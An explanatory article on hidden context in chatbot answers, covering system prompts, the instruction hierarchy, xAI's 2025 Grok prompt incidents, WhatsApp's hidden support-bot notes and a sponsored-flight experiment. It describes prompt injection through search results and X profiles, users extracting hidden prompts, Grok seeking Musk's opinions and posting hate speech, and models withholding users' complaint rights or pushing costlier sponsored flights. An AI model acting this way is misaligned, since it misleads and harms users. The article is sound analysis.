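# Hidden context in language model answers: how system prompts, conversation history and retrieved text change what a model says

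## What a chatbot reads besides the user's question

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that write text one small piece at a time. The model receives a user's question as part of one long text, though its answer looks like a reply to the question alone. The question is often the shortest part of that text. The rest may include instructions from the companies behind the service, the earlier conversation, stored notes about the user and documents from a search. Everything the model receives before it produces a given answer is called the context.

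Hidden context is the part of a chatbot's input that the reader of the answer did not see. Much of it is routine, such as the date or the format for a web search. Some of it changes what the answer recommends, mentions or leaves out, and the answer may give no sign of this. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) point out in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that users may then blame or credit the model for behaviour that comes from somebody's instructions.

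Three parties can contribute to the context. The developer is the company that trains the model. The operator, such as a shop with a chatbot on its website, builds a service on the model and sets its instructions. The user types the questions. One company can be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

### How software assembles a request

Each time the user sends a message, the service's software assembles a text and passes all of it to the model, because the model keeps no running record of the conversation. The contents and their order vary between products, but a typical request starts with the system prompt, the instructions that a developer or operator places ahead of the conversation. These instructions may give the chatbot a name, a tone and a list of subjects to avoid. The software usually adds the date as well, because a model has no clock.

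The model also reads descriptions of tools, which are programs it can use, such as a web search or a calculator. Each description explains what the tool does and how to format a request to it. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for how its models should behave, describes how a model uses tools (OpenAI, 2025). The model writes a message addressed to the tool, and the software runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model marks its reply as finished. A single reply can therefore depend on several rounds of searching and reading that the user never saw.

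The software may also insert memory, which is information about the user from earlier conversations. It adds the previous turns of the current conversation (a turn is what the user or the model contributes before the other responds). It may also search for relevant passages and add them, a step called retrieval. The user message, which is what the person has just typed, usually comes near the end.

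The application, not the model, labels each message to show where it came from. According to OpenAI, operators can send messages labelled as the model's own that the model never wrote, so the model may continue a conversation that did not take place.

Software converts text into tokens, which are often a word or part of a word, and a model can process only a limited number of them at once. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the service cuts it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the cut or which parts of the conversation are still available to the model. Other services use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. With either method, the text in the model's context can differ from the conversation on the user's screen.

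### How the context enters every word of the answer

Write *c* for the context and *y* for an answer made of *T* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*_T. The probability that the model produces this particular answer is

$$P(y \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid c,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given", and the large symbol on the right means "multiply the terms together". At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the whole context and the tokens already written. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If an answer had three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, its overall probability would be their product, 0.27.

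The model conditions every token on the context *c*, so a line in the system prompt can affect the two-hundredth token as well as the first. It also conditions each token on the ones before it. If a change in the context makes "No" more likely than "Yes" as the opening word, the sentences after it will mostly give reasons for "No".

The formula does not separate instructions, evidence and questions. A shop's sales advice and a page from a safety manual are both part of *c*, and any difference in how the model treats them must come from training and from the labels. Some models also write out their reasoning before the final answer. Those tokens are part of *y* and influence what follows, although OpenAI shows users and operators at most a summary.

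### One question under three contexts

In a hypothetical example, a customer looking at a portable heater asks a chatbot, "Can I leave this on overnight?" The model and the wording of the question stay the same throughout.

Suppose first that the only addition is a retailer's system prompt, with instructions to give short, upbeat answers that mention the product's strengths and to refer detailed safety questions to the customer service line. The model would probably say that the heater has a thermostat and a switch that cuts the power if it tips over, that it suits bedrooms well, and that customer service can help with anything further. Every statement may be true, but the customer could still come away thinking that the answer was yes.

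If the retailer's prompt is replaced with a remembered fact, that the user has a baby who sleeps in the back bedroom, the chatbot warns that the baby could overheat in a small closed room and suggests warming the room first, then switching the heater off. That advice may be useful, unless the note is three years old or the heater is for the garage. Someone who received only a copy of the answer would not know why it mentions a baby.

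In the third version, the context includes a page from the heater's manual, which forbids use while people are asleep. The chatbot now answers "No" and gives the manual as the reason. If the search had returned the manual for a different heater, the chatbot might have given a wrong answer just as firmly.

In the formula, the probability of opening with "No" might be 0.2 with the retailer's prompt and 0.9 with the manual. A real service could well include all three additions at once, giving the model an instruction to be upbeat, a reason for extra care and the manual's prohibition. The customer would see only one short paragraph in reply.

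### Who can see which part

The table shows the usual position. Products differ, and the entries for memory and retrieval depend most on who runs those features.

| Part of the context | Person chatting | Operator | Someone shown only the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions added by the developer | Usually no | Not always | No |
| Operator's system prompt | Usually no | Yes | No |
| Date and tool descriptions | Usually no | Its own, but perhaps not the developer's | No |
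| Memory | Sometimes, on a settings page | Yes, if it runs the memory | No |
| Earlier turns | Yes, but not which ones the software cut | Usually yes | No |
| Retrieved documents | Sometimes, as links or excerpts | Yes, if it runs the search | Only what the answer cites |
| User message | Yes | Usually yes | Only if somebody included it |

At least one experienced programmer was surprised to find that a model can receive information the operator did not supply. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5 through its programming interface, which operators' software uses to reach the model. Willison sent the words "current date" without a system prompt, and the model replied with the correct date, 15 August 2025. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French. Something other than his own text had supplied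 the date, and his system prompt had not displaced it.

Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what appeared to be the fuller hidden text, which included a default level of detail of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison could not confirm that text but suspected that it was accurate. When he asked GPT-5 about the setting without naming a number, the reply was "about 3/10". The date is well established, and the rest is probable. Even a default this mild could account for part of the difference when an operator compares the length of two models' answers, though the operator never chose the setting. Two months later, the October 2025 Model Spec stated that OpenAI may insert such messages and that its customers may not know that they exist or what they contain.

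### Which instruction should win

When several parties write parts of the text a model reads, their instructions can conflict. Developers train models to resolve these conflicts with an order of priority called the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes the question of which instruction prevails from ordinary instruction following, which concerns whether a model carries out a given instruction.

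The order of authority in OpenAI's 2025 rulebook has six levels. Fixed rules that nobody can override in a conversation come first, followed by OpenAI's own instructions, then the operator's, then the user's. (OpenAI's documents call the operator a "developer" and reserve "system message" for text from OpenAI.) The fifth level holds defaults that an implicit request can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate voice implicitly lifts the default against swearing. The sixth level covers tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages, which have no authority unless a higher instruction grants them some.

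To apply the order, the model should first gather every instruction that might be relevant and give each one the level of the message that contains it. It should then drop any instruction that conflicts with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level one, or that a later message at the same level replaces. It should follow the instructions that remain.

In an example that Wallace and colleagues published in 2024 and Neumann and colleagues reproduce, a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night, and the model searches the web. One result contains an instruction to email the user's conversation history to a stranger. Another gives the score, 121 to 105. The model should report the score and ignore the instruction, which is an example of prompt injection. A prompt injection is text in a document or link that a model may treat as an instruction against the wishes of the user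 or operator.

Both results came from the same level, which has no authority to instruct the model, but the model should still use one of them. The hierarchy ranks instructions, and an answer can draw on facts from any level. In the heater example, the model doesn't have to follow instructions in the manual, but the manual's warning is the best evidence available. The retailer's request for an upbeat tone outranks a customer's request for bluntness, but the model can be upbeat and still mention a fire risk. OpenAI commits its own consumer products to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It encourages but does not require operators to do the same, subject to its usage policies.

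OpenAI replaced this rulebook on 29 October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The main addition for hidden context is a section on memories, past conversations and tool results. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade-press report, the model should not use such material merely because it is available. A preference the model has inferred must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. So a model that remembers a user's liking for short answers should still write a long one when the user asks for it.

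These rules are a goal, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that its models do not yet fully follow the document, partly because training cannot cover every situation. Tests suggest that other models also fall short. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models system prompts that conflicted with user messages over format, wording or style, so that a program could check which instruction each model followed. Some models favoured the system prompt, some leaned towards the user, and for others the placement of an instruction made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, usually followed the user. It is not yet known whether conflicts over safety or meaning would produce the same results.

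Stating in the prompt which instructions take priority helps little. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) draws this conclusion from IHEval, a 2025 benchmark on which models performed much worse when instructions conflicted. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes a harder test, with up to twelve levels of priority across 853 tasks, on which the best of 13 models scored 42.7 percent. Few chatbots need twelve levels, so that score is weak evidence of how models handle a simple conflict between a shop's instructions and a customer's. Developers are also training models to handle such conflicts. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides training tasks in which lower-priority messages are designed to make the model break a rule, and a program checks whether the model followed it.

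The wider literature does not settle how far an operator can rely on written instructions. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what such instructions achieve. Only testing the model can show whether it does what the author of a system prompt wanted.

### What real system prompts contain

Most of the text in leaked system prompts is closer to a technical manual, though press coverage tends to pick out the odd or political lines. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 prompts from 62 vendors, taken from four public collections in June and July 2026. A simple program sorted each paragraph by its main function. It assigned 58 percent of the words to tools and procedures, 12.4 percent to formatting and style, 7.4 percent to memory and context, and 5.4 percent to safety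 policy.

Lines with emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL" follow the same pattern. The researchers counted 639 about tool use and 56 about harmful content. They also found 286 files that ask for brevity in one place and thoroughness in another, though the two requests may apply to different situations.

These prompts averaged 5,630 words for chat assistants, and some were several times longer. For five Claude models, the researchers could compare the prompt that Anthropic, the developer, had published with a leaked version. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Safety policy made up 34.5 percent of the published prompts but 8.9 percent of the leaked ones, because the leaked prompts add instructions for tools to much of the same text. Four of the leaked prompts contained between 76 and 94 percent of the published wording, which is some evidence that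 they are genuine. The fifth contained only 38 percent.

The collection is far from a random sample of chatbots in use, because it holds whatever enthusiasts managed to extract and chose to post. Anthropic and OpenAI account for 210 of the 407 files. Only 31 files are official publications, all from Anthropic. Nobody has verified the other 376, which may be incomplete or altered. Some files duplicate one another, leaving about 370 distinct documents.

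The sorting is also rough. The program chose the right category for 35 of the 48 paragraphs checked, or 73 percent, and one person assigned the broader labels by hand. So the finding that tool instructions take up far more text than safety policy seems more reliable than any exact percentage. Word counts are also a poor measure of influence because, as Patsakis and colleagues point out, a single sentence can be decisive. In the heater example, the line sending safety questions elsewhere might be one among hundreds. The study did not test whether any of the prompts changed a model's behaviour.

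### Telling an effect of context from chance

Testing a chatbot's behaviour requires more than one answer from each version. The software picks tokens partly by chance, so the same context can produce a warning about the heater on one run and none on the next. Two screenshots with different answers are therefore weak evidence that the versions behave differently.

The remedy is to repeat each condition and compare rates. Suppose a tester decides in advance what counts as a warning, then asks the heater question 20 times with the manual in the context and 20 times without it, each time in a fresh conversation with everything else unchanged. Of the 20 answers with the manual, 18 warn against overnight use, compared with 11 of the 20 without it. If the manual made no difference and the 29 warnings fell at random among the 40 answers, a gap of seven or more would occur about 3% of the time, so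 the manual probably affects the answers.

The size of the effect is less certain. The observed rates are 90 and 55 percent, a difference of 35 percentage points, but with so few runs the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 57 points. A single pair of answers would be far less informative. If 90 and 55 percent were the true rates, one answer from each condition would agree about 54 percent of the time, hiding the effect. Another 5 or 6 percent of the time, the pair would suggest the opposite effect.

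It also helps to alternate the two conditions instead of running one batch on Monday and the other on Friday. Developers update models, and services switch users from one model to another, so an answer can change even when the context stays the same.

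## Grok in 2025: how small edits to a system prompt changed public answers

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. People can use it as a private assistant or type "@grok" in a post on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can read the reply and see when it appeared. xAI trains the model and writes its system prompt, so the company is both developer and operator.

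Grok's answers caused scandals in February, May and July 2025. Each time, xAI blamed text in the model's context but gave a different account of how the text got there. Some later writers have confused these accounts.

### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025. On the weekend of 22 and 23 February, X users asked it who spread the most misinformation, using a setting that displays the model's reasoning. In that reasoning, as TechCrunch (2025) reported, Grok mentioned an explicit instruction not to name Musk or Donald Trump.

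Users also found the line in the system prompt, with slightly different wording. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes it as "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Such a line applies to retrieved documents, so the model can still name either man but has to ignore the pages that would support doing so. Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" in one answer, quoted from Business Insider in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Grok Briefly Censored Criticism of Musk and Trump* (2025).

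TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour once, and by Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, confirmed that an employee had added the line "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. This is the clearest of the three cases, despite the small number of recorded answers, because the prompt text, the displayed reasoning, the reversal and the company's admission are consistent with one another.

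Babuschkin added that he was glad xAI kept its prompts open. At that point xAI did not publish them, but it did little to stop users from extracting them. The Decoder (2025) noted that the prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said the instruction kept the text from turning up in answers by accident.

### May: "white genocide" in replies about baseball

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies on X. For several hours it answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics and got a reply that turned to South Africa. The same thing happened to a user who had posted a picture of a dog, according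 to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). It also happened in a reply about the name of the television channel HBO, and Fortune (2025) asked Grok to explain that reply.

xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Somebody had got around the company's review process for prompt changes, it said in a statement that Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes. The statement did not include the line itself.

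The only known version of the wording comes from Grok. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and newspaper columnist, got the bot to recite what it presented as its instructions, and Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reproduces them. The recited text required Grok to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". A model can invent a plausible prompt. In a separate exchange that Futurism also describes, Grok cited users' posts and news reports as evidence of tampering, so it may have pieced the text together from such material. But the clause about unrelated queries would explain why Grok raised the subject in replies to questions about other things. It is safe to conclude that a political instruction existed, but its exact wording is uncertain.

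On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI attributed that answer to the same unauthorized change, according to a letter from members of Congress, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). The altered prompt reportedly also included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives, which The Decoder suggested Grok had applied to the Holocaust.

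After the May incident, xAI promised to tighten reviews, set up round-the-clock monitoring and publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub keeps a dated record of each change, called a commit, so outsiders could now compare successive versions of a prompt.

### July: instructions that were missing from the public files

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* (2025) that the company added several lines to Grok's published prompts at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 6 July. One line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another told it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated.

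On Tuesday 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off its replies at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. The new lines in Grok's published system prompt looked like the cause, and the programmer Simon Willison named them as his best guess two days later.

xAI gave a different explanation on 12 July. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI said, an update to the code that feeds the bot had started to append a set of old instructions that were no longer meant for use. They remained active for 16 hours. The company's engineers then ran ablations, which are tests that remove parts of a system to find out which part causes an effect. They blamed three passages, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also reproduces:

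- a statement that Grok is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- an instruction to match the tone and context of the post it was answering
- an instruction to write as a person would and hold the reader's interest

The bot's context includes earlier posts in the thread it is replying to. An instruction to reflect their tone may be harmless in a thread about football, but according to xAI, it led the bot to add more hate speech to threads already full of it when it should have declined. Engadget notes that some replies contained Nazi references no user had asked for, so matching the thread's tone can't explain all of the replies.

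In its July statement, xAI blamed a faulty code update and did not mention an unauthorized change. Neumann and colleagues apply the "unauthorized changes" explanation to the July replies, but xAI gave that explanation for May. In their letter, members of Congress quoted the phrase in connection with 14 May and asked separately what happened in July.

### The edits of 9 to 15 July

xAI revised its published prompts several times in the following week. Neumann and colleagues reproduce these excerpts from the commits for the function that answers posts on X:

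| Date of commit | Change | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Removed | "The response should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" |
| 12 July | Added | "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated" |
| 15 July | Removed | "You never parrot the crap from context" |
| 15 July | Added | "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" |

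The permission to be politically incorrect was therefore gone for about three days. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates its removal to 8 July, and time zones may explain the discrepancy. The line about parroting seems meant to stop the bot from mirroring hostile threads.

Other revisions from that week were more cautious. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"* quotes a version that instructs Grok to support politically incorrect statements with "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" and to treat the opinions of both X users and the media as biased. This version also allows Grok to ignore a demanded format when a political question is subjective.

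The company's products did not all use the same system prompt. On 11 July, two days after the commit that removed the "politically incorrect" line, Willison found the line in the prompt of a newer model, Grok 4. Claims about what "Grok's prompt" contained on a given day therefore need to specify the product.

### Why Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes how he reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict", and requested a one-word answer. In its displayed reasoning Grok noted that it had no personal opinions and that a search might help. It then searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Its searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts,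 and it answered "Israel".

Willison found no line about Musk in the system prompt, though such a line would have been the simplest explanation. Grok repeated its prompt when he asked for it, and the text called for sources representing all sides of a controversy. The instructions for the search tool did not mention Musk either.

Willison's explanation started from a line in the system prompt: "You are Grok 4 built by xAI." The model could connect xAI with Musk from its training. When a user asked for an opinion that it did not have, it inferred that its owner's opinion was relevant and searched for it. The posts it found then became part of the context for the answer. xAI confirmed the main steps on 15 July, saying that the model searched for the views of Musk or the company "to align itself with the company". Someone who read the prompt beforehand would have had little reason to expect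 these searches.

The wording of the question also seemed to matter. When Willison replaced "who do you" with "who should one", Grok ran three web searches and two X searches and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok did not consult Musk's posts when asked about the best type of mango. Another user who asked the original question saw Grok search for its own past statements and answer "Palestine". Several people recorded searches for Musk's views, so there is little doubt that these happened, but a handful of single runs can't show how often they happened or how much the wording mattered.

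By 13 July xAI had written in a comment in the prompt file that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later it added the line about independent analysis, which also bars Grok from basing answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

xAI fixed a related fault on the same day. Grok has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, and it found the "MechaHitler" meme. Jokes about the previous week's replies had entered the context through retrieval. According to Willison (2025), xAI made a separate edit for this problem. The new text told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases.

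### How much the prompts explain

The New York Times ran the most direct test of whether the system prompt caused the changes, as described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Its reporters used Grok's programming interface to ask 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of neutral statistics. With the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

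The newspaper found that by 11 July the updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. That means at least 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without xAI's editorial instructions, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

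The newspaper's test is better evidence than a comparison of public answers before and after a change. WBUR (2025) describes one such comparison. A user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates". xAI could have edited the prompt, the model or something else overnight. The newspaper's reporters changed the prompt themselves and kept the questions the same, so the prompt is the most likely reason the answers differed.

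No one could have explained the replies of 8 July from the public files alone. Willison checked the history of xAI's published prompts and found that the passage about offending people who are politically correct never appeared there. He also noted that xAI updated those files by hand, so they could differ from what the bot was running.

The dates give some support to xAI's account. The published line about political incorrectness had been in place for about 31 hours when the old instructions became active, and xAI restored a very similar line on 12 July. If such a line were enough to cause the outburst by itself, the outburst should have started earlier or returned after 12 July. The comparison is imperfect because xAI had taken other measures by then. On the evening of 8 July, it said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*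 (2025) that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. xAI also released only the conclusions of its ablations, not counts of how the bot behaved with and without each line.

Experts disagree about how much a few lines of text can do. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted in Willison's *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, objected that a small edit to a system prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. He took the episode as a sign of a looser approach to safety at xAI, even if the prompt set off the behaviour.

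Both explanations could be right. The appended lines may explain why the replies appeared on 8 July and not a week earlier, and the model's training may explain why those lines were enough to produce them. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying model, but that only addresses what had changed. Giving the same lines and threads to several companies' models would help to separate the two effects.

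Answers can also change while the prompt stays the same. After the February incident, Grok became more reluctant to name Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation. The Decoder reported that in tests from April it no longer named them, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training is one possible reason. When someone asked for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point". xAI has published little about Grok's training data or how it trains the model to behave.

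Outsiders could investigate Grok because they had an unusual combination of records. The bot's replies were public and timestamped, although X appears to have deleted many of those from May. Grok would usually recite its prompt, xAI kept dated versions of the prompt from May onwards, and the API let reporters rerun old prompts. A user of a private chatbot with secret instructions would have had only the answer.

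### Publication and later incidents, to 2026

xAI was still publishing prompts in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed files for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts. They also included text that xAI inserts ahead of requests from other companies' software. The list did not cover Grok's personas, which are characters that users can choose to talk to. Their prompts came to light when Grok's website exposed them by mistake, as 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports. One of them instructed the chatbot to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world.

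The updates then appear to have stopped. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks GitHub projects, listed the last change as six months old, which would date it to around November 2025. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. The old Grok files were still online, but they are a poor guide to what xAI's current models receive.

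The company did release one newer set of instructions in July 2026, when it published the code of Grok Build, a programming assistant, after researchers found that the tool had been uploading users' entire code repositories. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), a Chinese report, notes that the main system prompt contains no instruction to maintain secrecy. The prompts for its sub-agents, helper models that take on parts of a task, include instructions not to reveal their contents to the user.

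Later incidents had other causes. Masnick and Bode's *Stories filed under "grok"* describes a scandal around the turn of 2026, when Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children. Users had requested these images. IBTimes UK (2026) reported that in August 2026 users found that text in their X profiles could make the bot post offensive messages. This was a prompt injection, so even a complete and current copy of xAI's system prompt would not have contained the text responsible.

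The 2025 edits also did not make Grok's answers reliably favourable to its owner. Landymore (2026) reported in Futurism that Grok was still criticising Musk publicly on X in November 2026.

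## WhatsApp's support chatbot: instructions about what not to say

X users discovered xAI's instruction about Musk and Trump partly because Grok displayed its reasoning. Users of a company's support chatbot usually see only the answer. In October 2026 a software company found instructions for such a chatbot in the help pages of WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. Some of the instructions listed advice the chatbot should not give.

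### Hidden notes on 80 help pages

On 8 October, Redact, which sells software for deleting old posts and messages in bulk, noticed text in the code of WhatsApp's help pages that never appeared on the screen. The company then read all 545 pages that the help centre links to and found 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them, according to its founder (Saltman, 2026, *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*). Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, reports that the blocks sat near a page element called "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude" (LLM stands for large language model).

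The label suggests that WhatsApp stored notes for its chatbot alongside the articles they concerned. When somebody asked about deleting an account, for example, the software would have retrieved the article on deletion and passed it to the model with its note. If so, each note entered the context only when the software retrieved its article, and would not have appeared in a copy of the chatbot's system prompt.

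Most of the notes were harmless, but two were of a different kind. Some of the harmless ones referred users to other support channels or explained that refunds for WhatsApp Plus go through the app store, according to Cornelißen's *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (2026). Others clarified words that people confuse. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) mentions one that protected users by telling the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age.

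### Account deletion and legal action

WhatsApp lets people delete an account only from inside the app, on their main phone and with a working number. Anyone who has lost the phone or the number has to wait for WhatsApp to remove the account. According to the visible help page, WhatsApp removes deactivated accounts after 30 days and inactive ones generally after 120 days, or 365 days in the United States.

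A hidden note beneath that explanation repeated the waiting periods and added three prohibitions. The first was: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The other two barred the chatbot from suggesting that WhatsApp could delete the account manually and from recommending the use of a different phone with an active number.

The second note was on the page about reporting and blocking, and it applied once a user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action. From then on, the chatbot was not to quote or interpret WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, or comment on the company's liability. It was also not to refer to privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, "including when a user raises them directly". It was to direct people with legal questions to a qualified legal professional.

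The Hacker News describes two similar instructions. The page on deactivated accounts gave waiting as "the ONLY correct answer" for a user who had lost their number. Another note told the chatbot to say that WhatsApp handles reports internally, and to give no further steps or timeframes.

WhatsApp's public documents contain more information. WhatsApp's *Privacy Policy* (2026) for the European region, which took effect on 2 July, tells users that they may complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission, WhatsApp's lead regulator under the GDPR, or to any other competent authority. WhatsApp (2024) used the same sentence in a notice for people who message WhatsApp users from other apps. The policy also says that users can always ask for their information to be erased.

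The chatbot had instructions to withhold information about complaints that the company publishes. Its instructions on deletion conflict less with the published policy, because a right to request erasure does not mean that support staff can delete an account immediately. The European policy covers only users in Europe, but the note made no exception for them.

### Why an omission is hard to notice

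Suppose a user in Dublin has lost her phone and asks the chatbot how to delete her account. It correctly replies that WhatsApp will delete the account after 120 days without use, but doesn't mention that she could complain to a regulator. She has no reason to doubt this answer. If the chatbot had claimed that no regulator deals with such problems, she could have looked that up and found that it was false. But she would notice the omission only if she already knew that regulators take complaints like hers.

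Asking whether she had any other options may not help, since the same note would still be in the context. Even someone who noticed the omission could not tell from one answer what had caused it, because a model may also leave out the regulator to be brief.

The second note would sometimes have been easier to spot, because a user who asks about the GDPR by name and gets only a referral to a lawyer can see that the chatbot avoided the question. But someone who mentions a lawyer without knowing which law applies would see nothing odd.

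### WhatsApp's explanation

WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug, since fixed, had exposed them in the pages. In the statement Saltman reproduces, a spokesperson said these chatbots should focus on helping people with WhatsApp and were "not to offer legal advice".

There is a good case for such a policy. Air Canada's chatbot once promised a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline eventually had to honour it (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Ads in AI Chatbots?*). WhatsApp serves people under many legal systems, and a chatbot that applied European law to a user in Texas would mislead that user. If support staff really cannot delete accounts manually, telling the chatbot not to suggest it prevents a false promise. Operators also commonly keep such instructions private, but a bug made WhatsApp's easier to see.

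This defence applies to much of the second note, which deals with liability and the interpretation of legal texts, but much less to the sentence about regulators. Telling somebody where to complain is not legal advice in any strict sense, and WhatsApp does it in its own policy. The sentence also applied to people who hadn't mentioned the law and only wanted to delete an account. WhatsApp could have told the chatbot to avoid interpreting the law and to link to the privacy policy's section on users' rights. The bug that exposed the notes to outsiders doesn't explain why somebody wrote the sentence about regulators.

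### What remains unknown

Redact has a commercial interest in stories about how hard it is to delete things, and it chose which of the 102 notes to feature most prominently. But the wording can be checked in the Internet Archive, whose 9 October copy of the deletion page contains the sentence about regulators. The sentence is gone from the 18 October copy. WIRED's journalists checked the archived pages themselves, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026).

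Nobody outside the company knows how long the notes were in use. Redact first saw them on 8 October and last saw them late on 15 October. By the early hours of 18 October, all 102 blocks were gone, including the harmless ones. Removing every block fits a display bug fix better than a decision to withdraw two instructions, so the chatbot may still receive the same notes by another route.

How the chatbot answered is also unknown, because Redact read the instructions but not the replies. If the chatbot would rarely have mentioned a regulator anyway, the note changed little. Only repeated runs with and without the note could test this. The prohibition is specific enough to suggest that somebody at WhatsApp had seen such a recommendation or expected one, but that is a guess.

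Other companies' assistants may have read the notes too, since the text was in the code of public pages and not all software removes hidden text before passing a page to a model. A well-trained model that does read such text should give it no more authority than instructions an outsider has planted in a web page.

### Experiments with sponsored flights

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of a different instruction that serves the operator, one that favours sponsors. They tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking website. In the system prompt, they named three sponsoring airlines, chosen at random for each trial, and asked the model to favour them without strictly requiring it. One version read "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". A user then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model could recommend a cheap flight or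 a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The three versions of the instruction produced no statistically significant differences. The flights had similar schedules, so without the instruction there would have been little reason to recommend the expensive one.

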